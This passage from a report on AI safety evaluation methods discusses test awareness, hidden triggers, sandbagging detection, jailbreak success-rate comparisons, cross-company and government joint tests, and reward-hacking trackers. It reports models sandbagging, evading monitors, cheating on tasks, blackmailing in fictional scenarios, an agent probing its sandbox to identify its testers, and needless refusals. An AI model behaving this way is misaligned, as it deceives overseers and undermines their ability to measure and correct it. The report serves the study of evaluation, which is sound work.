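Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that hid its awareness would get a low score, just like a model that had none.

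Testers can also count how often a model mentions testing without being asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using simulations where the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Their count included hypothetical and uncertain remarks.

| Model | Mentions testing, without written reasoning | Mentions testing, with written reasoning |
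|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 made no such remarks, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. The measured rate also depends on the counting method, because a second language model ran the simulation and could rewind the conversation and try another approach when the model under test voiced suspicion. Counting only the last version of each conversation gives a lower rate than averaging over all versions, as in the table.

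A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without written reasoning mentioned testing less than 1 per cent of the time, although their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Models may also fail to mention other things that testers look for. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If a new model mentions testing less often than an earlier one, it could therefore be less aware of being tested or less likely to disclose that awareness.

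### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Souly and colleagues saw models mention that they might be in a test, carry on with the task, and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 was sometimes unsure about the scenario but rarely challenged it openly. If this is typical, frequent remarks about being tested are only weak grounds for doubting a pass.

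OpenAI's revised card for Astra similarly distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This counts as oversight gaming only if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A developer that reports only the rate of metagaming may therefore make its tests look less trustworthy than they are.

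AISI's evidence that models behave the same when they suspect a test is limited, however, because none of the four models in its study sabotaged anything. Runs in which a model remarked on being tested had the same result as runs in which it didn't, but that would also happen if the model was aware of the test in every run and behaved well because of it. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, a tester has to change the model's awareness and check whether its behaviour changes.

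Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can check whether it behaves differently because it is being tested. They find a pattern of internal activity that differs between test-like and real situations, suppress it (a technique called steering), and run the same test again. If the model misbehaves more often, its awareness of being tested was probably reducing its misbehaviour. Li and colleagues cite several such experiments from 2025 and 2026, including some by Anthropic on its own models, in which steering changed behaviour relevant to safety. Awareness of being tested therefore affects results in at least some models.

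Steering can damage a model's general ability or change something other than its awareness of being tested, so testers should also suppress unrelated patterns of the same strength and check that behaviour stays the same. The pattern used to represent that awareness may also capture only part of it, in which case unchanged behaviour would be weak reassurance. Outside testers can rarely use steering on closed models.

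Li and colleagues recommend that developers report awareness scores alongside safety results. The rate at which a model mentions being tested is more useful if the report also states whether testers could read the model's reasoning and gives separate results for runs without such mentions. Suppose a model behaves well in 500 independent runs and mentions testing in 180 of them. Dropping those 180 runs raises the upper bound on its failure rate only from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. The larger uncertainty is that the model may have recognised the test in the other 320 runs without saying so, and recalculating the bound does not remove it.

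### What black-box tests cannot rule out

Black-box testing examines a model only through its inputs and outputs. Srivastava considers a model that is safe except under a certain condition, called a trigger. The trigger is rarer in tests than in real use. If no test input contains it, the model gives the same results as a safe one.

The mathematics resembles the calculation for a clean run. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of real inputs that do, and L the extra harm that the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that m random test inputs all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the harm in real use will be wrong by an average of at least:

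(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 real ones, and always makes the dangerous model cause harm. That model then has a 95 per cent chance of passing all 520 trials. If it did, the usual formula would put its failure rate below 0.57 per cent, but it would cause harm on 10 per cent of real inputs. Srivastava's formula gives an average error of at least 2.4 percentage points. If the safe and dangerous models are equally likely, a direct calculation shows that even the best possible estimate has an average error of 4.7 points.

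About 30,000 trials would give a 95 per cent chance of meeting this trigger at least once. But no number of trials is enough if the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, because that never occurs in a test.

Srivastava's results are weaker for testers who choose their own inputs, as red teams do. One bound covers a trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs, but such a trigger would be just as rare in real use. With a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed error is at most 0.0025 percentage points. Srivastava shows that testers who choose their inputs can miss a large danger only by assuming a trigger that nobody can produce without a secret key, and the proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

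All these results concern worst-case models. Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply that ordinary training produces hidden triggers, and the main theorems assume that a dangerous model shows no sign of danger on any other input. The results therefore do not show that a false pass is likely, but a developer who wants to rule out such a trigger needs evidence from outside the test, such as how it trained the model, what the model's internals show, or how the model behaves after release.

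Access to internals helps if a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity, can recognise when the trigger is active. Srivastava calculates that if the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the trigger is active, evaluators would need about 62,000 samples from tests and as many from real use to estimate the harm to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

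That calculation assumes the tester has samples of real use, which the black-box tester lacked. The tester could run the model on those samples and grade the answers without using a probe. By the inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 samples would achieve the same accuracy. Probes are worth the extra effort mainly when the harm is hard to see in the answers, as when a model underperforms on purpose. For other harms, the priority should be getting test inputs that resemble real use.

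### Making tests more like real use

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may look fake, for example because a simulated tool returns implausible results, or the task may be one the model would expect only in a test. They worked mainly on the environment, starting from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the users and computer systems that another model deals with. They then copied Claude Code's tools and message formats so that the simulation would look like that coding agent in use at Anthropic.

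To check the result, the researchers took coding sessions from AISI's own staff, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. Accuracy on such pairs is roughly comparable to AUROC, so 62 per cent is far below the 0.89 that the best model reached on Li and colleagues' mixed collection. However, all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged its own simulated sessions, so differences in style may have affected the answers.

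The simulation was less convincing on the tasks that mattered, which gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, for instance while preparing data to make a future model less inclined to preserve itself. Models could still tell these sessions from real ones, often because the stakes were so high. AISI argues that this suspicion does not undermine the test if models meet the same tasks equally often in real use, because they will be suspicious there too. This is plausible for research tasks that AI companies already give their models, but less so for rare emergencies, because a model may see many of them in tests before it meets a real one.

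An automated grader flagged a few cases of sabotage in this study, but every case AISI's staff checked was a false alarm. However, the two newer Claude models often refused to start the tasks, and those refusals don't show what the models would do while working. AISI also warns that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

There are also practical limits to how realistic a test can be. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into the sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Any test an agent can explore may contain clues its designers overlooked, and more capable agents will probably find more of them.

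Another approach is to build the test from records of real use. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had the results checked for misbehaviour. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matching tasks. Such tests include the ordinary variety of work that invented scenarios lack. They also show how often a model misbehaves in a known setting, which deliberately difficult tests cannot do.

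OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the result is mainly evidence about use inside the company. The checks also relied on Astra's written reasoning, which may have become less revealing. Records of past use contain few examples of rare dangers or of things people will try only with a more capable model. A model that did nothing wrong in 54,000 independent tasks could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 18,000.

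A test built from real conversations can still look like a test. In one technique, evaluators remove the last answer from a conversation and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried removing up to nine messages, but the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked like a test. They advise using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested where possible. A developer usually has these from an earlier version, but an outside tester may not.

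### An auditing game to detect sandbagging

Realistic tests help less against sandbagging, because a test of dangerous knowledge has to ask about dangerous things. Testers therefore also need methods for detecting underperformance. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI published the results of trying ten such methods.

One team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform, or sandbag, unless the input contained a password, which let the team measure their true ability. The other three were benign, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could arouse suspicion. A second team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how any of them had been trained. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be benign. It had 160 person-hours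 before it was allowed to train the models, and 80 more afterward.

To win, the second team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to both sandbagging models and at most 50 per cent to every benign model.

| Model | Truth | Estimated probability of sandbagging, before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
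| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the team was right about one of the five models. It raised false alarms on all three benign models and concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. With training access, it was right about two. It raised false alarms on two of the benign models and correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger, but it wrongly reversed its verdict on Oak because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises.

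These counts are too small to give useful error rates. Three false alarms out of three could occur with a true rate as low as 37 per cent. The rules also rewarded extreme estimates, so the team probably overstated its confidence. In an earlier trial with simpler models, a team using only transcripts and prompts caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

| Method | What the tester does | Result |
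|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Looks for mistakes that seem deliberate | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; many false alarms |
| Prompting | Tries prompts that might raise the score | Some benign models gained more than Cedar |
| User personas | Has the model write the user's side of a conversation | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than benign models |
| Deception probes | Looks for internal activity typical of dishonest statements | Pointed to Cedar on many tests; false alarms on others |
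| Sandbagging probes* | Looks for internal activity typical of instructed underperformance | About as useful as deception probes; missed Oak |
| Fuzzing* | Adds random noise to the model and looks for higher scores | Small gains, with or without sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Breaks internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
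| Training on the same test | Trains on one correct answer | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers; some gains in benign models |
| Training on other tests | Trains on one test and measures another | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Trains the model to stop refusing | No gains |

The researchers tried the methods marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Success under those conditions is weaker evidence that a method would work in a real evaluation.

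The deception probes show how hard it is to use internal evidence. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and relying on them would have improved the team's answers. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits of speech, and the team could not be sure what they were detecting. Srivastava's calculation assumes that the tester knows how accurate the probe is, which nobody knew in this case.

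### Extra training before capability tests

Training on the same test worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer, Cedar performed above the level its password unlocked. In a check after the game, the same method raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. But benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept the team wrongly convinced that it was sandbagging.

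A tester who only wants to know what a model can do does not need to know why training improved its score. If the score after training stays below the threshold, the pass is stronger evidence, whether the original score was low because of sandbagging or because of poor prompts. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy. A score that rises above the threshold is harder to interpret, because training can also add ability. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training was not ability that Oak had been hiding.

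The training has to use the same kind of task as the test. Oak sandbagged on one kind of task, and training it on other kinds made almost no difference to that sandbagging. For a dangerous ability, someone therefore has to write a correct answer to a dangerous question or find a safe substitute close enough to work. Open-ended research may have no agreed correct answer. Taylor and colleagues suggest rewarding good results instead, but they did not test this approach, and it requires a reliable way of judging results.

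Both sandbaggers also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and followed a rule that researchers had directly trained into them. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might resist the training, or it might be easier to catch because it would have to reason about when to hold back. Monitoring its written reasoning could help in that case, but when OpenAI told Astra to underperform and evade its monitors, the model did so undetected. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it tends to. A developer that relies on written reasoning to rule out sandbagging should therefore run the same test on its own monitor and publish how often the monitor detects the sandbagging.

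## Comparing results across models and developers

People often apply a pass beyond the model and the test that produced it. A customer may want to use test results to judge whether one developer's model is safer than another's. A regulator may treat an outside evaluator's result as confirmation of the developer's, and a developer may release a new version based on tests of the old one. Kaur explains that these conclusions don't follow automatically, because a measured rate of harm depends on the model, how testers try to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling of test cases. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

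When an evaluator runs one test on two developers' models, the comparison is fair only if the test is equally hard for both and the grading is equally accurate. Using the same prompts does not guarantee this, because a tool format or a grader may suit one developer's models better. When two evaluators test one model, we should expect their results to match only if they used the same version, safeguards, settings and budget, and counted the same events. A pass for an old version applies to a new one only if no change between them affects what the test measured.

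### When attack success rates are comparable

Evaluators often compare safeguards by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) produces a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The rates must represent quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

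One well-known comparison fails the first condition. A study reported 89 per cent success for a new jailbreak, which varies the settings that control how a model chooses its words, and 31 per cent for an established one. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and the study scored only the most promising answer. The established method had one attempt. A method that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20 per cent at almost every setting, so most of the apparent advantage came from the number of attempts.

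Repeating the same requests can also turn a pass into a failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. In their main test, none of the requests succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature setting, half of the requests drew at least one answer that a language-model grader counted as harmful. Two developers who tested in these different ways could therefore report different results for equally safe models.

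The second condition concerns the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected score as:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models both give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the grader classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it catches 76 per cent of harmful answers (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a measured rate of harmful answers of 46 per cent. For the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, which gives 60 per cent. The measured rates differ by 14 points although the true rates are the same. An evaluator who knows the grader's detection and false-alarm rates for each model can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by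 the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. If a model never gives a harmful answer, its measured rate is the grader's false-alarm rate, so a ranking of very safe models may only show how often the grader wrongly flags their answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of grader can reverse the order of models. They attacked three open models with PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps refining the prompt, and scored the results in three ways:

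| Grader | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (success means no refusal phrase) | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 is the most vulnerable of the three according to the classifier and the least vulnerable according to the language model. With 50 requests per model, some of these gaps could be chance, but a fall from 60 to 8 per cent on one model is too large to be chance. The largest disagreement came from attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted 96 per cent of these attacks as successes, while the language model counted 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted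 those as successes because they contained no refusal.

The test requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had labelled as prohibited political uses of OpenAI's models. Only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers borderline or harmless requests scores as less safe than one that refuses them, although it may only be more useful. Developers also have different policies, so a comparison between them needs its own definition of harm.

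### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer filters for the tests, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the same tests on their own models for comparison.

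| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 1,250 simulated conversations, led and graded by versions of Claude | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than Claude; o3 did about as well as Claude or better |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in those conversations | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Fictional scenarios that give a model a reason to blackmail someone | o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
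| Anthropic | Secret sabotage during an ordinary task | Claude models succeeded more often |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up |
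| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Several of these results depended on the setup. Anthropic used a text-only scaffold built for Claude instead of OpenAI's own mechanism for calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, often by announcing a tool call and then ending their turn without making it. The scaffold also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. Tool errors can make a model look safer than it is. Bowman and colleagues thought the errors mattered for complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation, but not much for the results on misuse.

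Adapting the setup to each model makes scores harder to compare. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent in the standard one. The lower score can be compared with other models' scores in the standard setup, but the higher one is a better estimate of what the model can do. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore need to test a model in a common setup to rank it against others, and in the best setup available before they pass it.

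Grading also favoured some models over others. After reading many of the answers to the forbidden questions, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between its own reasoning models and Claude. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, which often redirected a request instead of refusing bluntly. In one case, a landlord asked for polite ways to turn away families and disabled tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for screening tenants, and the grader marked the reply as a successful attack.

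Refusals complicate comparisons even when the grading is correct. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 factual questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 30 of the other 90 wrong. The first model makes half as many false statements per question asked, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with a third of the second model's. Which model did better depends on whether the evaluator divides errors by questions asked or by answers given, and a report should give both rates.

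Each company had also designed some of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, conversations that people had found would lead OpenAI's models to break their instructions. Claude did well, but OpenAI cautioned that it might have other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. Such tests tend to make the other company's model look better than it is. Giving attackers the same amount of time with each model would be fairer.

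The models' ranking on misuse differed even between Anthropic's own tests. In the main set of simulated conversations, o3 resisted misuse as well as the Claude models or better. When a second automated auditor chose its own lines of attack, in 50 investigations of each model, o3 had no advantage. Both companies said they were not aiming for exact comparisons, and the exchange is better evidence about which behaviours exist than about which company's models are safer. One problem it found was that GPT-4.1 explained how to prepare a biological weapon when given a flimsy pretext. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much coordination, and suggested that publishing test materials would reach more evaluators.

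### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have studied the same difficulties in three joint testing exercises held by the network NAAIMES. The second, reported in 2025, tested models in conversation and used one automated judge. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third, which tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The aim was to learn how to test agents, so the report does not name the models.

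In the fraud and leakage strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful. Others were ordinary tasks in which a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, and others were vague enough that a careless agent might leak something. Two language models judged each run, then human annotators did. According to the annotators, Model A, a large closed model, passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. Model B, a smaller open model, passed 23 per cent on average, ranging from 14 to 35 per cent.

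The gap between the two agents is much larger than chance would produce with 156 tasks. Differences between languages are harder to interpret, because a pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and each agent attempted each task only once. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40 per cent, but English led only for Model A. Both agents did far worse than the models in the conversational exercise, where some pass rates reached 99 per cent, although the models and tasks were different.

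Passing this exercise also required some competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and on the vague tasks it failed if it could not operate its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. An agent could therefore raise its safety score by getting better at using tools. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task, and French researchers proposed asking the judge whether tools had failed.

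The larger automated judge disagreed with people 15 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on the language, and the smaller one 23 to 41 per cent. These rates were often as large as the gap between the agents. Some disagreements were about whether the task was harmful. For example, the judges rated moving money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless. Others were about what the agent did. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people marked a failure for partial compliance, while some judges marked a pass. One judge recorded an outright refusal even after noting that the agent had begun the task.

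The judges were usually more lenient than people, which would produce false passes, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin Chinese. Relying on them would have made agents look less safe in Mandarin than in other languages. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes concluded that evaluators should settle such cases before the test and should try out the judge's instructions as carefully as they try out the tasks.

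The simulated tools also caused errors. A fake version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not support a common search format, so agents that searched in the normal way got errors. Translating a name in a task but not in the matching tool broke the tool. Some agents copied out a hidden malicious instruction without treating it as an instruction. This counts as resisting the attack, but it may only mean that the attack was unconvincing. In at least two English runs for Model A and five for Model B, the agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation.

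In the hacking strand, institutes changed one setting at a time for two open models, E and F. The models worked on 40 professional-level exercises from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. They normally had ten attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7.

| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Different benchmark | Largest effect of all, larger than the difference between the models |
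| Extra reasoning instructions in the prompt | No significant effect |
| Removing the command-line or Python tools | No significant effect |
| Higher temperature | Lower success for Model E, no effect on Model F |
| 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost no gain |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

Doubling the token budget barely helped Model E on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts, because it was using its tokens on unproductive work. Logs showing that a model ran out of tokens therefore don't establish that its budget was too small. Model F usually gave up long before the limit. Both models were weaker than today's best, which do gain from larger budgets, so evaluators should give models the same budget but check how changing it affects each one.

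Two models with the same temperature setting can still differ in how much chance affects their answers. Model F's configuration, for example, also excluded unlikely words, which may be why a higher temperature did not affect it. The institutes also read transcripts for bugs in the virtual machines, such as missing or incorrect files, which could affect one evaluator's runs and not another's.

On about half of the InterCode tasks (49 per cent for Model E and 57 per cent for Model F), the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two institutes that each ran such a task once could easily get opposite results without either making a mistake. A reader should check whether a disagreement between evaluators exceeds the variation between one evaluator's repeated runs before attributing it to differences in method.

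### Cheating rates from different evaluators

Independent trackers now publish comparisons across many developers. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest in the test, and 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

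The precision of these figures depends on the number of runs and the number of scenarios. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, a rate of 0.8 per cent implies at least 125 runs in total, because one case of cheating in 100 runs would be 1 per cent. But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so the gap between Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. To reach 62.8 per cent, a model has to cheat in at least 16 scenarios. Even if each scenario counted as only one trial, 16 out of 25 would give a 95 per cent interval of about 45 to 80 per cent. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is therefore reliable. The order near the top may not be, but results for each scenario would settle that.

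A developer's name does not reliably predict these results. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The name has some predictive value, since OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the cheating ranking. But two other Google models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attackers with up to 15 attempts got past Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

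CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, produced quite different figures for cheating. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent, with Gemini at 75 per cent and Grok at 78. In Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models ranked ahead of Opus 5.5. The two tests do not cover all the same versions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Claude cheated much less than Grok in both, but with a limit of 5 per cent, Opus 5.5 would pass Gray Swan's test and fail CheatBench.

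Much of the difference in cheating rates probably comes from the tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in more than 30 per cent in other METR evaluations. A cheating rate is therefore mainly useful with a description of how tempting and visible the shortcuts were. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios, found that the behaviour was also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. One of CheatBench's authors told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be enough to control it.

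Evaluators also define cheating differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered several kinds of shortcut, including skipping a required check, inferring the answer from details around the task, and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, a language-model judge and a detector for edits to the test files to measure cheating on programming problems. It found that the judge worked very well in clear cases and that the hidden tests added little. An evaluator who used only the detector would miss an agent that hard-coded the expected answers without editing the test files.

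### Whether general capability predicts safety

Developers could do much less testing if a general capability score predicted the results of safety tests. The evidence that it can is stronger for dangerous abilities than for tendencies or safeguards. In Anthropic's sabotage test, each model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitor noticing. Claude models managed the harmful task more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model handled the work in general under that setup. After they adjusted for this, o3 was still worse at sabotage than expected and o4-mini better. General ability therefore helped predict sabotage ability, but with errors large enough to matter near a threshold.

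Resistance to attack follows general ability much less closely. In a public competition in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the organisers found little connection between a model's robustness and its size, general capability or reasoning time. Claude models resisted best, including the small and older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every model failed at least once in every category of attack. Against a selection of the strongest attacks, the models failed between 20 and 60 per cent of the time after one attempt and almost always after ten, so the differences between them nearly disappeared.

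In South Korea's contribution to the joint exercise, by contrast, larger models generally passed more of the fraud and leakage tasks than smaller ones. There was one exception on fraud, which may have come from the automated judges, since the institutes suspected that the judges had mislabelled some failures. The two results are compatible because passing the fraud and leakage tasks partly required competence with tools, while resisting a determined attacker did not.

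A low general score can therefore support a pass on a dangerous ability if the evaluator knows how closely the two have been correlated in similar models. It cannot support a pass on honesty or safeguards. A high score on one safety benchmark also doesn't show that a model would do well on another, as Google's results on cheating and prompt injection illustrate.

### Applying an old pass to a new version

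Developers replace models so quickly that a published comparison is often out of date. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results of its exchange with Anthropic appeared, and Anthropic had already tested Claude Opus 4.1. Compared with Opus 4, Opus 4.1 improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). A model's behaviour can therefore change even when its version number changes only slightly.

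Some passes stop being valid when a model becomes more capable. OpenAI noticed that Claude sometimes resisted attacks in rare languages such as Guarani only because it did not understand them. A later version that reads Guarani better could lose that protection even if its safety training is unchanged. The same applies to a model that passed because it used tools poorly or lost track of long tasks. A developer who wants to apply an old pass to a new version should therefore know why the old version passed.

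An old result also provides limited statistical evidence about a new version. Suppose the old version had no failures in 300 independent trials and the new one has none in 60. Based on the new trials alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9 per cent. Combining them with the old trials would lower it to 0.8 per cent, but only on the assumption that the two versions fail equally often, which is what the developer is trying to show. If the test takes few resources, the simplest solution is to run it again in full.

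Reusing old results makes more sense for tests that take weeks, such as expert red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps novices. A developer can run a quicker, related test on the old and new versions and compare them task by task. Suppose the threshold is 25 per cent and the slow test put the old version's success rate at no more than 10 per cent. If the quicker test shows that the new version is at most 8 percentage points better, its estimated success rate on the slow test is at most 18 per cent, still below the threshold. This argument works only if a gain on the quicker test corresponds to a gain of similar size on the slow one, which the developer should show with earlier pairs of versions. It also fails if the new version comes with a new tool, a larger token allowance or a change in safeguards that the comparison didn't include.

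### A checklist for a matched comparison

An evaluator who wants to compare two models, or to check another evaluator's result, can work through these points:

- Define the number before the test, for example "the share of 200 requests that draw at least one harmful answer in ten attempts".
- Record the exact version and date of each model, its system prompt, its reasoning setting and the safeguards that were active.
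- Run every model in a common setup and also in the setup that suits it best. Rank the models by the common setup and judge a pass by the better of the two results.
- Allow the same number of attempts and the same token budget, and report how often each model reached the limit.
- Give attackers equal time with each model, or use attacks that nobody developed against any of them.
- Hide the models' names from the graders, and measure missed harms and false alarms separately for each model and language.
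- Count refusals, tool failures and invalid runs separately from safe behaviour.
- Compare the models task by task, and publish the number of runs and failures for every scenario.
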